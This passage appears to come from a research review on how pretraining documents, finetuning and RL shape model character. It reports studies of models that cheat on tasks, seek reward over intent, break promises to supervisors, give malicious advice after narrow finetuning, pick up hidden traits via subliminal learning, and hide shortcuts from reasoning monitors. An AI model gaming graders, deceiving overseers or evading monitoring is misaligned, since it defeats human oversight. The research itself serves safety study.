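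On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of realistic chat, the two document-trained models scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tests with tools, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, no clear difference remained on average. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the document behaves. That would also help explain the odd result with the smaller models.

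OpenAI's result does not directly contradict Anthropic's finding that the effect of documents survives RL. Anthropic's RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, so later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's tasks rewarded only correct solutions. Anthropic's documents also explained a constitution, while OpenAI's were stories and reports about particular choices. Nobody has varied these two factors separately.

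In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, in which models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained one group of models on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter, with rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, and another group on documents about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples of the task in which the two approaches led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which approach was right.

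At first, the documents a model was trained on determined which approach it took. When the two approaches later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on documents about profit. The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite approach.

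| Documents | Behaviour measured | No conflicting examples | 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | Picks the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

This is less surprising given Bayes' rule, since only the conflicting examples favour one approach over the other, and 164 of them can outweigh a strong prior. But it is a serious problem for a developer whose later training data contain a few bad examples. The developer could also easily miss it, because the model trained on the conflicting data retained its knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

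Documents also helped only weakly with rules that the finetuning examples didn't show. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in finetuning and covered the other two only in the documents. The largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A model with 27 billion weights improved only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' examples of these two clauses with descriptions. Descriptions alone therefore helped less than descriptions with examples, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that the two work best together.

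The finetuning method also mattered. On another model, training on charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

### Rewarding character directly

RL can also instil character without any documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added to OpenAI's usual RL tasks a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Each conversation put a trait under some pressure, for example by giving the model a reason to overstate a scientific result.

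The resulting model outperformed a compute-matched model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. Training on trait conversations only about health still improved results on tests unrelated to health, and training on conversations that left out health and science still improved results on health tests.

This is some evidence against the view that good behaviour generalises only if it is taught with explanations or documents. But one of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, so the reward partly covered reasons. The variety of situations and training on the model's own attempts may also have mattered, as in the earlier comparisons of RL and SFT.

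The trained model was also harder to prompt into harmful behaviour, but remained just as responsive to prompts asking for helpful health advice. Finetuning on bad medical advice worsened its behaviour less than it worsened a comparison model's. But that comparison model had not gone through any RL, so the protection may have come from RL in general.

### How far developers' results can be trusted elsewhere

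Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tested their own models, mostly with data and training methods that outsiders cannot reproduce. Kutasov and colleagues warn that details they haven't documented may affect other developers' results. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating.

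Two facts support the main comparisons. Anthropic ran them on models pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have learned about the test from the web. The best datasets also did well on a broader assessment. But the team compared many datasets on the same three honeypots, and the top-scoring dataset in such a comparison usually looks a little better than it is.

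The perfect scores of recent Claude models are weaker evidence for any single method, because Anthropic changed other training data, RL tasks and rewards at the same time. The overall result is supported by *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of tests for similar misconduct, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasons for doing so in 99.5% of scenarios. But the original scenarios are now widely known. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of them with newer models from several companies and concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios. OpenAI has a related worry that documents about AI misconduct may make a model better at recognising a test instead of better behaved.

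The practical lessons are more likely to transfer than the percentages. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both found that rewriting responses was the most valuable step in making the data, and Google DeepMind advises developers on a budget to save their best model for it. Both also found that models learn unwanted habits from overly narrow data. It is less certain that training on documents can make a model apply a value in situations the examples don't cover, because this held in Anthropic's tests but only weakly in the most controlled outside tests. A developer can check it on a small scale by leaving some principles out of the examples and measuring whether the model follows them. Searching later training data for examples that reward the opposite of the intended value is also worthwhile, since fewer than 200 such examples reversed a model's choices in the trading task.

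## What unintended priors come along with the intended ones?

Every training example has many properties besides the one the developer chose it for, and a model may learn any of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A pneumonia-detection model learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. In both cases the unintended rule fitted the training data about as well as the intended one, so good training results couldn't show which rule the model had learned.

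When the training data are compatible with several outcomes, the result can depend on chance as well as on the starting model's prior. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order each time. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen. The trained models claimed identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and one learned to declare that its own answers deserved full marks. This was a toy project whose reward was unusually unconstrained, but any reward that doesn't specify a character leaves the model's character partly open in the same way.

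### How a narrow flaw spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with insecure code. The model also began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. It advised a bored user to try random expired medications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog essay from September 2026. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

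The educational control is informative because it kept the security holes in the code and changed only the apparent reason for them. Bayes' rule gives a simple account of why the reason matters. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a malicious character start at 1 to 10,000, and that such a character is ten times as likely as a decent one to put a security hole in someone's code without telling them. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, so after four examples they are even. If the user has asked for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would write it, so the odds don't change. Real training shifts the odds much more slowly than this.

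*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found evidence for such a character inside the model. The OpenAI team finetuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight further subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers caused none. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors, which are harder to find, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

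The team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature that became more active after the bad finetuning had responded most strongly in ordinary web text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the finetuned models suppressed their misconduct. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and a search of a million web documents traced the features to stories of villains and domination. The broad misconduct therefore seems to come from pretraining, with finetuning only selecting it.

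RL can also make a model broadly misaligned, even though a score carries little information. This happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports informally that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT, but does not extend this to other model families. Developers should test after both SFT and RL, since either could be the source of an unintended prior.

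Checking the data helps, but a dataset can do harm even when most of it is correct. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. The toxic persona feature was already rising when 5% were wrong, although the ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to cut the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, but the model repaired this way remained more likely to write insecure code.

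To catch the problem before release, a developer has to ask the model about subjects the finetuning didn't cover. Wang and colleagues used 44 such questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. Even this can miss milder forms of the problem. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed the problem in 0% of its answers to those questions, but it deceived and sabotaged oversight more in other tests.

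### Naming the unwanted behaviour during training

If what a model learns from bad examples depends on the apparent reason for them, the developer can supply a harmless reason. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour before each training example, and leave it out when the model is in use. In a toy case, they finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. With "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, the trained model answered new requests in English but still often used capitals.

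This is probably because SFT pushes hardest on unlikely words. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 1% to 95%, the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't cover capital letters, so the model still has to learn to use them.

Inoculation also worked on emergent misalignment. One short instruction casting the model as a malicious assistant greatly reduced it for three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and a harmless-looking set of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction has to describe the behaviour, since a similar one that mentioned code but no errors had no effect. Inoculation also doesn't remove the narrow flaw, as the models trained on insecure code kept writing it.

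Later tests suggest that inoculation can hide a trait instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained model identified as Hitler in 31% of answers. With inoculation, it did so in nearly all answers when the prompt included the instruction used in training. The paper presents this as one possible outcome, not a pattern to expect. But Tan and colleagues had seen something similar. Telling their inoculated model that it writes insecure code brought back the broad misconduct, even though they had never trained with that instruction.

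A likely cause is that attaching an instruction to every example teaches the model to associate the trait with that instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore leaves the instruction off a small set of examples that are free of the unwanted behaviour. This reduced leakage and kept more of the wanted behaviour, though a user could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with added weights and reports fewer surprising triggers.

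Before training, a developer can also test whether the instruction reliably brings out the trait in the model. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation works better when it does. In *Inoculation Adapters*, several instructions failed this test, possibly because the model refused harmful requests, and asking it to play a villainous advisor worked better. After training, the developer should run the safety tests with the inoculation instruction and paraphrases of it in the prompt, as well as with the prompt customers will use.

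### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A finetuned model can pick up a trait that inspecting its training examples would not reveal. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences. A student finetuned only on those numbers sometimes acquires the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Gemma model with 4 billion.

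Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student generally need to share a base model. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Let the student start from weights w, and let the teacher be the same network after a small change εd, where d is the direction that gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJd, where J is the matrix of how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

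Δw = η·ε·JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The part of this movement that lies along d is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖², which is never negative. So whatever the inputs are about, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the trait, and usually moves it closer. If the student comes from a different base model, its weights are organised differently and d has no particular meaning for it.

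The calculation covers only a single small step and assumes a teacher that acquired its trait through finetuning, whereas the cat-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the finetuning method. It focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service works, so the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remain hard to explain either way.

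SFT on another model's output is known to transfer hidden traits. On-policy distillation could transfer them too, since specialists and student usually share an origin. Using a teacher from a different model family is the obvious precaution, but several of the experiments described earlier found that students learn best from teachers similar to themselves, and the same similarity lets hidden traits through. Tan and colleagues have early evidence that inoculation blocks the transfer, but the developer has to know which trait to name.

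The Gradient essay warned in 2023 that repeated training on AI output would make it hard to tell where a prior came from. Subliminal learning makes that worry more concrete, because a developer can't identify the source by reading the data, even in principle. The developer can record which model wrote each dataset and under which prompt. To test for inherited traits, it can compare the student with a second copy trained on similar data from a teacher without the suspected trait. If only the first copy has the trait, its teacher is the likely source.

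### Learning to please the grader

RL can also teach a model to work out what the grader rewards and supply it, because this earns a high score on almost every task. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and a model that cares about the developer's intention behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. Stating in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't reliably distinguish them either. One model recognised the setup as a test and sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward that.

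The team's solution was to change what the model believes about its grader, using synthetic document finetuning:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, with about 10 million tokens on each side.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and measure how often each uses the first style.

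If the first copy uses that style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The grader and user must have opposing preferences, because in trials with documents about only one party, models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it was wrong about the model trained to please users, which had probably learned its role least well.

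They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as RL went on, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results on the other two were mixed. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

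| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. So the documents didn't teach it to lie, but the belief that the grader wanted honesty was enough to make it mostly stop lying. A developer who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that the model was honest.

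Training a model to cheat strengthens the tendency. In an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points, and in Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. Astral Codex Ten describes a related experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated freely but refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was visible. This misbehavior is much narrower than emergent misalignment, and a safety test without a visible grader would have missed it.

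There is little evidence yet that any method eliminates reward-seeking. Adding more varied tasks may not help, because a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly will get top scores on those too. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation partly reduces the problem. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model. The full o3 study used 36 finetuned copies per checkpoint, but a developer who wants to answer one question needs only two.

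### Predicting which traits will rise

A trait that earns no reward itself can still spread during RL if it tends to occur in outputs that are rewarded. Suppose 20% of a model's replies flatter the user, and a grader that ignores flattery happens to approve 60% of the flattering replies and 40% of the others. If training leaves only the approved replies, the share that flatter the user rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%.

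The general rule is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training multiplies the probability of each output x by a factor w(x) that averages 1, and s(x) measures the trait, then

change in average s = Σ old(x)·w(x)·s(x) − Σ old(x)·s(x) = Cov(w, s)

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability, and zero when no output has the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrated this with GRPO on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Traits that were not part of the reward rose if they were positively correlated with it and fell if they were negatively correlated.

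Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a framework that splits the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. If 1,000 successful rollouts come from 10 kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind gets about 100 reinforcements. If they come from 100 kinds, that habit gets about 10, while a strategy that works on all of them can still be reinforced every time. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

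This complicates the advice to vary the training situations, which helped good behaviour spread in Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments. Variety seems to favour whatever generalises, including unwanted traits. The equation suggests scoring a batch of rollouts for both the trait and the reward before training, which takes little compute. If the two scores are correlated, the grader probably needs fixing first.

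### An accidental penalty on reasoning

Many developers watch for such problems by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which works only if training doesn't teach the model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

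A model can avoid a penalty of this kind either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the grader can't distinguish the two. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Any RL setup in which the grader sees the reasoning, even by mistake, is at risk, so it helps to check exactly which text reaches the grader before a long run.

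Counting the shortcuts the model admitted would have made this run look like a success. The share of shortcuts that go unmentioned is a better measure, but it requires a way to detect them without the model's reasoning, such as comparing its file changes and commands with what the task allowed. A review of Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the released model's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often evade monitoring of that reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.
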